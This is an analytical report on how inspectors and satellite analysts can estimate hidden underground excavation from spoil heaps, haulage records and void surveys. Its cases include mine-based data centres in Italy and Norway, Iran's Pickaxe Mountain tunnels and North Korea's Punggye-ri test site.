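During the digging, a trip ticket accompanies each load taken to a public fill site or landfill, so that officials can check that it arrived. These loads make up about 18 per cent of the expected tonnage, and the Development Bureau describes tickets only for them. For the rest, the waste chapter calls for a record of how much is recycled and where it goes. The planners also recommended cameras at the site's entrance and exit to deter illegal dumping.

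Sales should also leave records, because merchants normally sell aggregate by weight. At 25 tonnes a load, 5.02 million tonnes would take about 200,000 deliveries, and both seller and buyer should hold weighbridge tickets for many of them. An inspector with both sets could compare them and total the tonnes without a swell factor. Rock crushed at a quarry would be harder to trace, because the quarry might mix it with its own rock.

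The public can see only part of this. The environmental permit requires a monitoring report within two weeks of the end of each month throughout construction. An independent checker verified the fortieth report, for June 2022, and its appendices summarize the waste leaving the site. The Drainage Services Department's *Monthly Environmental Monitoring & Audit Report* (2024) shows that the series was still running in October 2024. Hong Kong's environment department publishes these reports online alongside the 2016 assessment, which is still available after ten years.

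Invoices and weighbridge tickets are private. Hong Kong tax law requires businesses to keep records for at least seven years, so invoices from 2023 should survive until 2030. Tax officials and courts can demand them, but a foreign inspector would need the companies' consent or a legal right of access. Camera footage probably disappears much sooner unless someone saves it.

An extra 500,000 m³ of excavation would add 1.35 million tonnes of rock, or about a fifth of the declared total. If the contractor left this rock out of its tables, inspectors might still detect it from the buyers' weighbridge tickets, but only if they knew which buyers to ask and asked before the tickets were thrown away.

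## Underground data centres in mines: space that leaves no new heap

Unlike the Sha Tin caverns, which the government wanted for their space, a mine is dug for rock that can be sold, and the space is left over. A data centre installed there later may add hardly any spoil, in which case an inspector looking for a fresh heap near the entrance will find nothing unusual.

Miller (2026) reports in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* that most underground data centres occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. The best-known one in North America, at Boyers in Pennsylvania, is in a limestone mine that closed in the early 1950s. Such projects can still require new digging. Of two openly declared European sites, the Italian one uses new rooms that crews dug inside a working mine, while the Norwegian one uses rooms that miners had already emptied.

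### San Romedio: new rooms in a working mine

The San Romedio mine is in Val di Non, in the Italian province of Trento. Mining began there in 1867 with black shale, according to *Engineers Versus Peasants?*, an ethnographic article about the data centre. The mine's owner went bankrupt in 2016. In 2017 a group of entrepreneurs set out to buy the company and its licences and to extract dolomite, a rock similar to limestone, for mortar. Provincial law lets businesses use the emptied spaces, and the mine now stores 40,000 tons of apples, 2.5 million bottles of wine and 1,200 wheels of cheese, according to the news site Rinnovabili.

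The data centre, Intacture, belongs to Trentino DataMine, a company owned by the University of Trento and four local firms. The university's *Intacture, the Natural Home of Data* (2024) puts the cost at €50.2 million, including €18.4 million from Italy's public recovery plan. The company finished digging in 2024 and opened the centre in June 2026.

The data centre is still small. Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Il vicepresidente Spinelli con il presidente di CINECA in visita* (2026), a press release from April, gives its power as 800 kilowatts in the start-up phase, rising to 6 megawatts in later stages. Gpi, one of the owners, lists the 6 megawatts as "installed capacity" in its release *A European First from Italy’s National Recovery Plan* (2026), but the Italian version describes them as the power at full operation. The computers can reach about 200 petaflops when running AI models. If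 that refers to 8-bit arithmetic, roughly a hundred H100 chips could do the same.

Crews dug new rooms to the required size for the Intacture data centre, although officials often describe it as the reuse of a mining void and Provincia autonoma di Trento planned in an early announcement to put it in a specific part of the existing voids. Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Inaugurato a Predaia il primo data center in una miniera attiva* (2026) reports 63,000 m³ of extracted rock and two galleries 170 metres long, 12 metres wide and 7 metres high, about 100 metres underground. If each gallery is 170 metres long, the two have a combined floor area of about 4,100 m² and a combined volume of at most 28,600 m³, less than half the volume of rock extracted.

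Part of the difference must come from connecting passages, plant rooms and the shaft to the surface. The news agency 9colonne, in *Italy’s first underground mine data center opens in Trentino*, also reports an extra tunnel, already dug for later expansion. Alternatively, 63,000 m³ may be the loose volume. With a swell factor of 1.5, that would be 42,000 m³ in place, almost exactly the volume of three galleries of the stated size. This match may be a coincidence, since it would leave nothing for the shaft and passages.

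The April press release also gives the length of the project's galleries as 15 kilometres, which cannot be right. At the stated width and height, galleries that long would have produced about 1.26 million m³ of rock, twenty times the published amount.

### Where the dolomite went

The provincial government states that all 63,000 m³ were reused. In Gruppo Miniera San Romedio's *Sostenibilità sotterranea per l'edilizia*, the mine's technical director, Francesco Francini, explains that dolomite goes into plaster, mortar and floor screed. It comes out clean and dry enough to use without washing, so the mine avoids the sludge that the Swiss aggregate plants produced. Francini also writes that the company plans the shape of its galleries around the needs of future tenants. The same digging can therefore supply rock for mortar and space for the data centre.

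If the crews had tipped the rock outside, the 63,000 m³ measured in place would have made a cone about 37 metres high. At 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre, a typical density for dolomite, it weighed about 176,000 tonnes, or some 7,000 lorry loads. The mine was already selling products made from the same rock, so someone counting lorries at the gate would have had no reason to connect them with a data centre.

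The buildings above ground attracted far more attention. The Plan's *Intacture, the data center inside an active mine in Val di Non* describes three buildings with planted roofs and a 40-metre shaft that carries power, data and air to the rooms below. Trentino DataMine first wanted to put the surface buildings on land that two hamlets held in common, including about 17,000 m² of woodland. About 50 residents began forming a group to contest the sale. Their appeal failed, but in May 2024 the company moved the buildings to private plots. The dispute created a public record of the project during excavation.

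### Lefdal: rooms that miners left behind

Lefdal, on Norway's west coast, is a former mine for olivine, a dense green mineral used in making steel. A data centre has operated there since May 2017, according to ABB, which supplied its electrical equipment. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* describes six levels with 75 chambers and room for up to 120,000 m² of computer floor. A spiral road 1,300 metres long, 14 metres wide and 8.5 metres high connects the levels.

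If the chambers are as high as the road, these dimensions give a combined volume of roughly 1.2 million m³, more than twice that of the hypothetical 500,000 m³ hall. Olivine rock weighs around 3.3 tonnes per cubic metre, so nearly 4 million tonnes had to leave the mountain, or about 155,000 lorry loads. Most of it presumably went to customers while the mine was working. The rock had already left Lefdal when the operator announced the data centre in 2015.

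The data centre has grown slowly. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine Datacenter officially opens* reported 45 megawatts of available power and cooling at the opening, with potential for more than 200. In March 2026 the investment company 3i Infrastructure gave the operating capacity as 37 megawatts, with another 43 contracted and under construction. The company completed its purchase of a majority stake on 28 August 2026. Most of the caverns remain unused, according to Oladimeji (2026), a writer for Baxtel.

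The main limit at Lefdal is the power supply, a company representative told Capacity in *Data Centre of the Month*, so space is evidently not the constraint. Liquid cooling also lets operators pack computers more tightly. BeBeez reports that equipment available at Lefdal supports 300 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the computers. At that density, 80 megawatts would fit into fewer than 270 racks. An estimate of Lefdal's computing capacity based on its floor area could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

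### What still needs digging

Even an existing mine may need wider access, a route for cables and air, and space for cooling machinery. Lefdal's road was a large advantage because it leads directly to every level. The mine's cooling system pipes cold water from the fjord through twelve heat exchangers on one of the levels. Neither the operator nor its owner appears to have published how much new rock, if any, crews removed to make way for the pipes.

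The quantities of rock are usually small. Intacture's shaft would have yielded only about 3,100 m³ even if it were 10 metres across, and a 200-metre pipe tunnel measuring 5 by 5 metres would yield 5,000 m³. Together these are less than 2 per cent of the rock from the hypothetical hall.

This rock would be harder to notice at a working mine, where it adds a few hundred lorry loads to the thousands already leaving, than at a closed one. Nobody should be bringing rock out of a closed mine, so even a small fresh heap there needs an explanation, though it could come from a safety repair or from a company testing whether to reopen the mine.

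### Comparing the hole with the books

An inspector who can enter a mine can also measure the void and compare it with the rock the mine has declared. Royalty officials already do this for ordinary mines. The US Bureau of Land Management checks whether companies that dig sand, gravel and stone on federal land it manages report the right amounts and pay what they owe. *An Overview of Data Collection and Analysis Methods for Calculating the Volume* (Frels, 2016), a guide for the bureau's staff, explains how to measure the pits.

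The method subtracts the pit's present surface from the original ground surface, much as PhotoSat compared its two maps of Peñasquito. This gives an in-place volume, so inspectors can convert it to tonnes without a swell factor. Frels warns that the total may include overburden, which staff must then subtract.

Frels also rates each technique by whether its results would be valid proof of production. Laser scans and models built from overlapping photographs qualify if surveyors tie them to known reference points. Tape measurements qualify only if certified surveyors take them, and satellite positioning points alone do not qualify.

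The guide is about open pits, and some of it does not apply to a mine like San Romedio. Aircraft cannot survey the chambers, and satellite positioning does not work under rock. A laser scanner on a tripod works, but it records only what is in its line of sight, so surveyors have to move it from room to room. An advantage of working underground is that surveyors can measure a chamber's floor, walls and roof, whereas in an open pit the original surface is gone and they often have to estimate it.

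### An invented mine with too much space

Suppose a limestone mine's declared sales since it opened total 3.24 million tonnes. Inspectors scan every chamber they can reach and find a void of 1.7 million m³. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, the rock removed from it weighed 4.59 million tonnes. That is 1.35 million tonnes more than the declared sales, which equals the weight of the rock from the hypothetical 500,000 m³ hall.

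Before treating this as evidence of undeclared building, the inspectors should look for ordinary explanations:

| Correction | Calculation (million tonnes) | Excess left (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 × 2.7 − 3.24 | 1.35 |
| Laboratory tests give a density of 2.6 | 1.7 × 2.6 − 3.24 | 1.18 |
| A previous owner dug 200,000 m³ before the sales records begin | 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.52 | 0.66 |
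| A heap outside holds unsaleable waste rock | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The density correction is under 4 per cent, but it removes 170,000 tonnes, about as much as all the rock dug for Intacture. Old workings are a likely explanation wherever a mine has changed hands, as San Romedio has. The weight of the waste rock is the least certain of the three because it depends on an assumed swell factor. A heap of 260,000 m³ could hold between 380,000 and 520,000 tonnes.

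The remaining 210,000 tonnes correspond to about 81,000 m³, still more than the volume of Intacture. Even this could be a measuring error. According to Frels, laser scanners are accurate to about 10 centimetres. In a gallery 12 metres wide and 7 metres high, a scan that placed every surface 10 centimetres too far out would overstate the volume by 4.6 per cent, or 78,000 m³ across the whole mine. Good reference points should prevent such a consistent error, but the inspectors would have to check them before accusing anyone. Unsold stock, rock used on site and sales under-reported to save on royalties could also account for part of the remainder, and none of these involves computers.

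Backfill, waste rock that miners pack into worked-out chambers, complicates the comparison. If inspectors take the size of the void from the mine's plans, backfill can explain an excess, because the excavated rock stayed in the mine. If they scan the open space, backfill makes the void look too small. Waste that occupied 100,000 m³ in the ground fills about 150,000 m³ of old chambers once broken, and the scan misses all of that space. Inspectors therefore need to know which chambers the miners have filled, and may have to drill into some of them.

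If the scanned chambers hold more space than sales and waste account for, the mine has at most dug rock without declaring it, and inspectors can see what the extra space contains because they have been inside it. If the mine hid a sealed hall but sold and declared the rock from it, sales and waste would add up to more than the volume of the scanned chambers. To detect this, inspectors would need reliable sales figures, and they could check the mine's books against buyers' weighbridge tickets.

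### Why a second survey helps

Most of these uncertainties come from trying to account for a mine's whole history at once. At active sites, Frels describes repeating surveys and comparing each with the one before. Earlier surveys of the same pit are typically the most reliable basis for calculating what a company has removed since.

If the hypothetical mine sells 300,000 tonnes a year, its void should grow by about 115,000 m³ between two annual scans, plus the volume of any waste rock excavated. Old workings do not affect the result because they appear in both scans. An extra 63,000 m³ would make the growth 55 per cent larger than expected from sales, far more than any plausible error in density could produce. In a calculation covering the mine's whole lifetime, the same volume was small enough to go unnoticed among the corrections.

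Repeated surveys would still not have detected Intacture if the mine had counted the dolomite dug from the data centre's rooms as normal production. At Lefdal, the size of the void could have matched the tonnage of olivine sold exactly, both before and after the computers were installed. To identify a data centre, an inspector would have to enter the chambers or look for power lines and cooling water that an empty mine would not need.

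## Pickaxe Mountain in Iran: heaps beside the tunnel entrances

Iran has never let United Nations inspectors into the tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, a peak in the centre of the country (Gambrell, 2026, *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*). Analysts have therefore followed the digging in satellite images since 2020, and a heap of rock was among the first evidence that it had begun.

### A pile that was not there in July

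On 2 July 2020 an explosion at Natanz, Iran's largest known uranium enrichment site, wrecked a building where workers had assembled centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to Israel Hayom (2026), Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told a parliamentary committee that a new assembly hall would go "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz" and that work had already begun.

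A former firing range south of Natanz served as a support area for road work and tunnelling, The New York Times explained in December 2020 in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. When analysts noticed changes there that October, they first thought it might be the site of the new hall.

For the same article, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at the Middlebury Institute in California, examined a newer image that showed what looked like two tunnel entrances on opposite sides of a ridge, with regraded roads leading to them. Lewis called a pile of spoil nearby "the major clue" because it had not been there in July. Allison Puccioni, an imagery analyst at Stanford, also saw trails of earth, paler than the hard-packed road, between the pile and the digging. The trails suggest that the spoil came from the digging, whereas a new pile alone could have come from a quarry or a road cutting.

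Lewis estimated the size of the hall from the distance between the two entrances, not from the pile. That distance left room for a building about as large as the one the explosion had destroyed. A month later, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2021) identified the entrances with certainty in *Update on Natanz*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that has monitored the site since.

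### Three mounds and a forecast that failed

By spring 2023 the mountain had four entrances, two on the east and two on the west, each about 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall. Two mounds of spoil lay on the western side and one on the eastern. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023) reported these details from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Lewis also works.

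By then, analysts had concluded that the complex would be large and deep, but the Institute based its argument mainly on the size of the mountain. In *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Hannah (2022) expected the halls to be deeper than those at Fordow, Iran's older enrichment plant inside a mountain, and thought the complex could have much more floor space than the destroyed building. In *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, Albright (2026) still argued from the available space, which could hold an enrichment plant as well as an assembly hall. The available space helps estimate how much Iran could dig, but the mounds are better evidence of how much it has dug, because the total volume of the halls and tunnels cannot exceed the volume of rock removed from them.

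The Institute used the mounds to judge progress. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Imagery Update*, found them largely unchanged between November 2021 and spring 2022, and inferred that most of the excavation was complete. A probable concrete plant had appeared, along with what looked like equipment for spraying concrete, which suggested to them that crews were lining the tunnels. They thought the site might be ready for initial operation in 2022.

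In July 2026, Albright judged that the site was still not operational, and Gambrell reports that digging continued after 2023. Water may explain some of the delay. It was flowing out of the main eastern entrance in November 2021, and in 2025 the Institute still linked it to possible geological problems there.

The forecast also assumed that the heap's size matched the amount of rock dug out. Rock can pass through a heap without changing its size, as with the planned stockpile in Sha Tin. An obvious use for the rock would be aggregate for a concrete plant. Builders at the Gotthard made their aggregate from spoil, though nobody has shown that Iran did the same. A heap can also grow when no one is tunnelling. Albright and Burkhard saw one growing quickly near a possible fourth entrance and attributed the growth to road grading and clearance.

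### Growing or only moving?

In June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Esfahan, but not Pickaxe Mountain. Three months later, analysts gave different explanations for a change in the eastern heap.

Strobel and Ley (2025) asked three experts to review satellite images for *After U.S. strikes, Iran increases work at mysterious underground site*, in The Washington Post. The experts took the heap's modest growth as a sign of continued tunnelling. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports the same conclusion from the newspaper's joint investigation with the broadcaster PBS.

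Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, describe a shift in the heap. They thought it probably shifted because crews were finishing one eastern entrance and covering the concrete extension of the other with rock. Building materials lay on part of the heap, which also suggested that crews were tipping little new rock there. They saw no acceleration and called the Post's headline and opening "hyped up". Burkhard contributed to both accounts and told the Post that the continued building was significant, so the accounts agreed that work was continuing but disagreed about its pace and the digging.

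*CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, an October 2025 analysis by Rodgers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, supports parts of both accounts. Rodgers compared images from 30 June and 30 September and concluded that Iran had stepped up construction. The images also showed gravel and sand being placed over two newly extended entrances, one of them on the eastern side. This supports the Institute's explanation by showing where the rock could have gone.

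Two height surveys could probably show whether crews had been tunnelling or had only moved rock from the heap to the entrance. If they had only moved rock, the heap would have lost about as much volume as the cover gained. If they had also been tunnelling, the combined volume would have grown. The heap's outline alone would not be enough to tell, because bulldozers may just have spread the rock.

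### Six years of radar and photographs

The most detailed public study of the site's history is CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (September 2026), by Rodgers and Douglas Comstock. It covers the roads and five points of interest at the mountain from 2020 onwards.

The main data come from two European satellite systems. Sentinel-1 carries synthetic aperture radar, which sends pulses to the ground and records how strongly they come back, by day or night and through cloud. Buildings, walls and graded roads appear bright against flat, undisturbed desert, which reflects little and appears dark. Sentinel-2 takes optical images with 10-metre pixels, which the researchers used to follow changes in bare soil. They compared images from both systems over time, then checked the result against much sharper photographs taken by an Airbus satellite on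 9 July 2026 and a Satellogic satellite on 9 August.

They divide the work into three phases:

| Period | Change in the images | CSIS's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Heavy change, with much newly bared soil | Initial construction, including roads |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Less change, except in late 2025 | Relative consolidation |
| January 2026 onwards | Stronger radar reflections along every road at once, less bare soil | Probable building indoors, with more reinforcement outside |

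In the third phase, the radar signal rose while bare soil declined, which CSIS attributes to vehicles, materials and compacted ground. If crews had been cutting new roads or spreading fresh spoil, bare soil should have increased, as it did in the first phase. The sharp photographs show new concrete on the roads and around the entrances, and crews flattening the spoil heaps and removing rock from them across the site. CSIS considers this typical of a project that has moved from excavation to fitting out.

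Natanz, 2 kilometres away, showed no change, so the cause of the surge was specific to the mountain. In July, Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) had reported activity at Pickaxe but little movement at Natanz, Esfahan or Fordow.

CSIS concludes that the roads were busier in 2026 than at any earlier time, but the radar evidence for this is less certain than the evidence for construction. According to the study, hard surfaces can reflect radar strongly, and concrete also hides bare soil, so new paving could have produced part of the signal without any extra traffic. On the 2025 dispute, CSIS writes that Iran sped up excavation that summer, but it places those months in the quietest of its three phases, which better fits the Institute's more cautious description.

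The study does not give a volume for the heaps or say where the rock went. Some of it may have covered the entrances.

Rapid construction continued after 17 June 2026, when Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was. Images could show trucks, concrete and disappearing heaps, but not whether the rooms inside held anything nuclear. CSIS could not confirm or refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. It thought enrichment was probably not under way, because it saw only construction vehicles and no increase in security.

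On 26 November President Trump said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Work may have slowed after August, or crews may have continued underground, installing equipment, which requires far fewer lorries than removing rock and leaves no heap.

### Why the heaps cannot give the depth

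The James Martin Center made the first satellite-based estimate of the complex's depth, 80 to 100 metres, using the size of the spoil piles and other satellite data. CSIS objects that the size of a pile can't be used to tell whether a tunnel was driven upwards, downwards or on the level, because all three produce the same amount of rock.

The objection is correct, and the size of the entrances can be used to show how large the uncertainty is. An opening 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall has an area of at most 48 m². If a tunnel of that size produced a heap of 100,000 m³, and the swell factor was 1.5, the rock filled about 67,000 m³ in the ground, enough for 1,400 metres of tunnel. Rubber-tyred vehicles routinely manage a slope of 10 per cent, so the far end could lie anywhere from 140 metres below the entrance to 140 metres above it. The heap limits the tunnel's length but leaves a 280-metre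 range of possible elevations, while the published estimate spans only 20 metres.

The layout is also hard to infer from the heaps. The hypothetical hall of 500,000 m³ would produce as much rock as more than 10 kilometres of tunnel with a cross-section of 48 m², so the heaps outside would look alike. The hall could hold a large computing centre or thousands of centrifuges, while the tunnel would be mostly corridor.

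Depth depends much more on the shape of the mountain. If a tunnel runs level, the depth of rock above any point is the height of the surface there minus the height of the entrance, and an elevation map gives both. The James Martin Center's "other satellite data" may well have included such a map, although the Los Angeles Times article does not list the data. CSIS describes the estimates as relying on spoil and does not mention the other data, so its criticism may be a little unfair to the centre. The criticism still applies to the tunnel's slope, which is unknown and cannot be determined from a heap or a map.

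Other published depths are much larger, and at least one is a mistake. Scientific American's *Ancient geology could insulate Iran’s nuclear centrifuges from bombing* (2026) puts the tunnels more than 300 feet down, in line with the usual estimate, but then describes the rock as a 5,275-foot shield. That is 1,608 metres, the height above sea level that The Jerusalem Post gives for the mountain, so someone evidently mistook the summit's altitude for the thickness of the rock.

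The Irish Times' *Suspected Iranian nuclear site may be beyond Trump's reach* (2026) attributes to the Institute the figure that the chambers at Pickaxe are about 2,000 feet deeper than Fordow. CSIS puts Fordow at 80 metres or more, so the chambers would be roughly 690 metres down. Even directly under the summit, chambers that deep would be about 920 metres above sea level. Comparing that with the altitude of the entrances would show how far the tunnels must descend. Until someone publishes that calculation, the figure looks like another comparison of mountain heights.

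CSIS calls the rock granite, whereas Scientific American describes andesite, a volcanic rock, with bands of limestone. The difference matters a good deal for plans to bomb the tunnels, but it has little effect on estimates of excavated volume made from the heaps. In the US highway table, the swell factors for granite and limestone differ by only about 5 per cent, much less than the uncertainty in either.

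### Soil put back over the entrances

A builder who fears an air strike can use spoil near a tunnel entrance to cover it. At Pickaxe, crews built the concrete extensions in channels cut into the rock, which made them easy to cover. By May 2022, earth covered the eastern extension. Albright and colleagues saw similar work in August 2025 at a separate, older set of tunnels nearby, where crews covered the entrances with thick concrete slabs and then soil.

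Satellites recorded the process most closely at Esfahan, where diplomats believe Iran has stored much of its enriched uranium underground. The tunnel complex there has three entrances. On 24 January 2026, fresh soil lay outside the southernmost entrance, and the door of the middle entrance was still visible. Five days later, dirt blocked that door. In *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) report that six loaded dump trucks were on the road to the entrances and others were filling up or waiting at a staging area nearby. They interpreted the work as preparation against air strikes.

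Iran International's *All entrances to Esfahan nuclear tunnel complex now completely buried* reports that images from 8 and 9 February showed soil over all three entrances. The Institute for Science and International Security found the middle and southern entrances unrecognisable and no longer saw vehicles around them. War broke out again on 28 February. According to L'Orient Today, the Institute expected soil to make the Taleghan 2 facility at Parchin equally hard to recognise.

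Albright and colleagues do not trace the soil at Esfahan back to tunnelling, so the case shows how quickly crews can cover an entrance, but not necessarily what became of an old heap. A bank of broken rock with sides at 37 degrees, just high enough to hide an entrance of the size found at Pickaxe, needs only about 700 m³, or some fifty lorry loads. Ten times that amount would still be less than 1 per cent of the 750,000 m³ heap from the hypothetical hall. If a heap of that size disappears, burying entrances cannot account for it, and an analyst should look for where else the rock went.

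Buried entrances are also hard to find without earlier images. An analyst whose first image of Esfahan dated from mid-February 2026 could have missed two of the three entrances, but comparison with the January images makes their positions clear. Anyone who wanted to use those entrances again would have to dig out the soil and put it somewhere.

### Heaps in old images

The heaps at Pickaxe were easiest to see while crews were digging. By the summer of 2026, machines had flattened some and were carrying rock away from others, and in a few years the site may have only graded ground and concrete roads. Inspectors can still use older images to examine the pile of December 2020, the three mounds of 2023, and the eastern heap before and after the summer of 2025.

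The usefulness of those images depends on their type. In a Sentinel-2 image, a heap covering one hectare fills about a hundred pixels, enough to date its appearance and follow its outline. To measure its volume, a surveyor would need stereo photographs like those from Peñasquito, taken close to the time when the heap was largest. After subtracting any soil from road works, the surveyor would have a minimum figure for the rock removed from the mountain, because crews may have taken some away before the photographs were taken.

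Sharp commercial satellite images became available only in 2000, so the public record is much thinner for tunnels dug before then. Even in 2002, the analysts who exposed the original Natanz plant had to order images by fax and wait weeks for a CD-ROM, according to the Deccan Herald article.

Heaps should be easier to measure at a new site near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from Pickaxe. According to Cook, an image from July 2024 shows the area before construction. Surveyors can compare any heap with that original ground. Visible work began in December 2025, and by 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances and what looked like an explosives store. One analyst thinks it could be a missile base, and the Institute does not rule out a nuclear purpose. If crews are still digging behind those entrances, they must be dumping the rock nearby or removing it by road.

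## North Korea's test site and Yongbyon: rock spread on roads and heaps that faded

Nobody outside Iran has established where most of the rock removed from the heaps at Pickaxe Mountain went. At Punggye-ri, North Korea's nuclear test site, satellite images from May 2022 showed that some of the spoil had been spread on the access roads. At Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, older heaps have become hard to see, and analysts used images up to 17 years old to find the tunnels the rock came from.

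### Grey rock on a brown hillside

The test site lies at the foot of Mount Mantap, 17 kilometres north of Punggye-ri village. North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests in tunnels there between 2006 and 2017. Analysts number the tunnels and also name their entrances after compass points, but the compass names have changed. The entrance they called the West Portal in 2013 is now the North Portal (Tunnel 2), and "West Portal" now refers to the entrance of a newer tunnel (Tunnel 4).

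38 North, a Washington-based website that analyses satellite images of North Korea, detected new digging at the North Portal within weeks of its start. *New Tunneling Activity at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site*, its report, describes no sign of work in late March 2013 and equipment in the yard by late April. On 13 May there were rails, a mining cart and a new dump about 125 metres away, where rock had slid at least 25 metres down the slope. The rock was light grey and the surrounding soil brown, which showed that the rock had come from inside the mountain.

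The carts and rock showed that crews were digging, but 38 North could not tell whether they were starting another tunnel, finishing an old one or clearing rubble from earlier tests. The heap then kept growing for years, which made a new tunnel by far the most likely explanation. 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site*, an article from early 2017, describes the heap as the largest at the site, shaped like a teardrop and about 100 metres long by 40 metres wide. The analysts tracked its growth against a small shack and a shallow pit near its edge. In late January 2017 fresh spoil lay on top of recent snow, so crews must have dumped it after the snowfall.

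A heap with that outline covers roughly 3,000 m². If it averaged 10 metres thick, which is only a guess, it held 30,000 m³ of loose rock, or 20,000 m³ in place at a swell factor of 1.5. That is enough for 2 kilometres of tunnel 10 m² in cross-section. If the heap averaged 15 metres thick, the tunnel could be 3 kilometres long. The outline alone therefore leaves the tunnel's length very uncertain, even though analysts knew where the rock came from and roughly when crews had dug it.

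The digging later moved to the new West Portal. In December 2017 about nine mining carts stood there, new rails ran across the top of the heap, and its southern side had grown a good deal, according to 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site*.

### Too much rock for the tunnels on the map

In May 2018 North Korea blew up the entrances to Tunnels 2, 3 and 4 in front of foreign journalists and showed them a map of the tunnels. 38 North's *The Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destroyed* (2018) compared the map with the heaps of excavated rock. North Korea gave the length of the West Portal tunnel as about 2,500 metres. On the map, the tunnels used for tests from the North Portal after 2013 totalled about 2,000 metres. If all the tunnels had the same cross-section, the West Portal heap should have been about a quarter larger than the heap that had grown at the North Portal since 2013, but the North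 Portal heap was much larger.

38 North thought North Korea might have dug more under the mountain than it admitted, but warned that measuring spoil heaps is "not fool proof". The North Portal tunnels may instead be wider, since a tunnel 4 metres square yields 78 per cent more rock per metre than one 3 metres square, or crews may have added rubble from the older test tunnels to the heap. Heaps can also lose rock, as in July 2013, when a flood washed away most of the one at the South Portal (Tunnel 3).

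A month later, 38 North's *More Potential Questions About the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destruction* (2018) added evidence that did not depend on the size of the heap. Ground photographs showed a landslide scar directly above the original tunnel, and the explosions extended the scar. Crews would have had good reason to dig a second tunnel around such unstable ground. The map, however, showed only one tunnel with branches, and journalists could not check it because North Korea did not let them past the entrance.

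Analysts had more success estimating the depth of the tunnels, which can't be worked out from a heap alone. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Next Nuclear Test* (2022), David Coblentz and Frank Pabian combined the amount of spoil with the locations of earlier tests, which seismologists had worked out from the shock waves. They estimated that the longest tunnel could end under the summit, beneath about 800 metres of rock. North Korea's map later placed the 2017 test directly under the peak. An inspector looking for a buried data centre would have no such shock waves to help locate the ends of the tunnels.

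### Spoil on the access road

38 North had predicted in 2018 that reopening the site would need major digging, which satellites would almost certainly detect. An image from 31 March 2022 showed heavily used roads around Tunnel 3 and what looked like a new heap nearby, while snow still covered the roads to the other tunnels. 38 North thought crews were digging a new entrance in stable rock beside the one North Korea had blown up. On 26 April there was still so little spoil that 38 North could not tell whether the new entrance was finished.

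By 9 May crews had started using the spoil as road material, according to *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site*, an article 38 North published that month. Grey rock covered stretches of the road south of the entrance, and a red dump truck loaded with grey material stood beside a support building. The analysts thought the rock was probably meant to make the road more durable. The dirt road runs along a riverbed, and after winter erosion and floods crews have to resurface it with sand, gravel or whatever else is available.

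That explanation is convincing. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022), heavy rain that summer set back repairs on the road to the northern and western tunnels, so there is no need to assume that anyone wanted to hide the rock. Whatever the reason, 38 North expected future estimates of the tunnel's length and depth to be less precise, because analysts could no longer rely on the growth of a single heap.

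### How far a road can take the rock

A layer 5 metres wide and 0.2 metres deep takes 1,000 m³ of compacted rock per kilometre, so covering the 17 kilometres of road between the village and the test site would take 17,000 m³. If compacted spoil takes up 1.3 times the volume it had in the ground, that is about 13,000 m³ of solid rock, enough for 1.3 kilometres of tunnel with a cross-section of 10 m². Crews at Punggye-ri covered only some stretches of road, but a single access road could absorb most or all of the spoil from a small tunnel.

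Spreading rock on roads works badly for a large hall. The hypothetical 500,000 m³ excavation would produce 650,000 m³ of compacted rock, enough to cover 650 kilometres of road, which is 38 times the distance from the village to the test site. The rock would cover 325 hectares, compared with 22 hectares for the 3-metre layer considered earlier.

| | Access road of 17 km | Rock from the 500,000 m³ hall |
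|---|---|---|
| Compacted volume | 17,000 m³ | 650,000 m³ |
| Lorry loads of 25 tonnes | about 1,400 | 54,000 |
| Length of road covered | 17 km | 650 km |
| Time at 108 loads a day | 13 days | 500 days |

Haulage would be a bigger problem than finding roads to cover. If crews spread all the rock along one road from the portal, the average load would travel 325 kilometres. A lorry could hardly make more than one round trip a day at that distance, so moving 108 loads a day would take at least 108 lorries. A dense road network around the site would shorten the trips, but crews would then spend about two years resurfacing every road in a district.

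Spreading the rock in thicker or wider layers, or putting some of it into embankments and yards, would reduce the distance. Doubling both the width and the depth would reduce it to about 160 kilometres. A project of that size would look like a large road-building programme, which would itself need explaining.

### Traces of spread rock

Fresh spoil is easiest to spot by its colour. At Punggye-ri, the grey spoil stood out against the brown road. *Geologic Site Characterization of the North Korean Nuclear Test Site at Punggye-ri* (Coblentz and Pabian, 2013) noted colour differences between the site's own heaps and recommended studying fresh spoil with satellite sensors that record many wavelengths of light. Such measurements might help match rock on a road to a particular tunnel, if the rocks differ enough. Mud, dust and traffic will gradually dull the colour, so the best time to look is soon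 after crews lay the rock.

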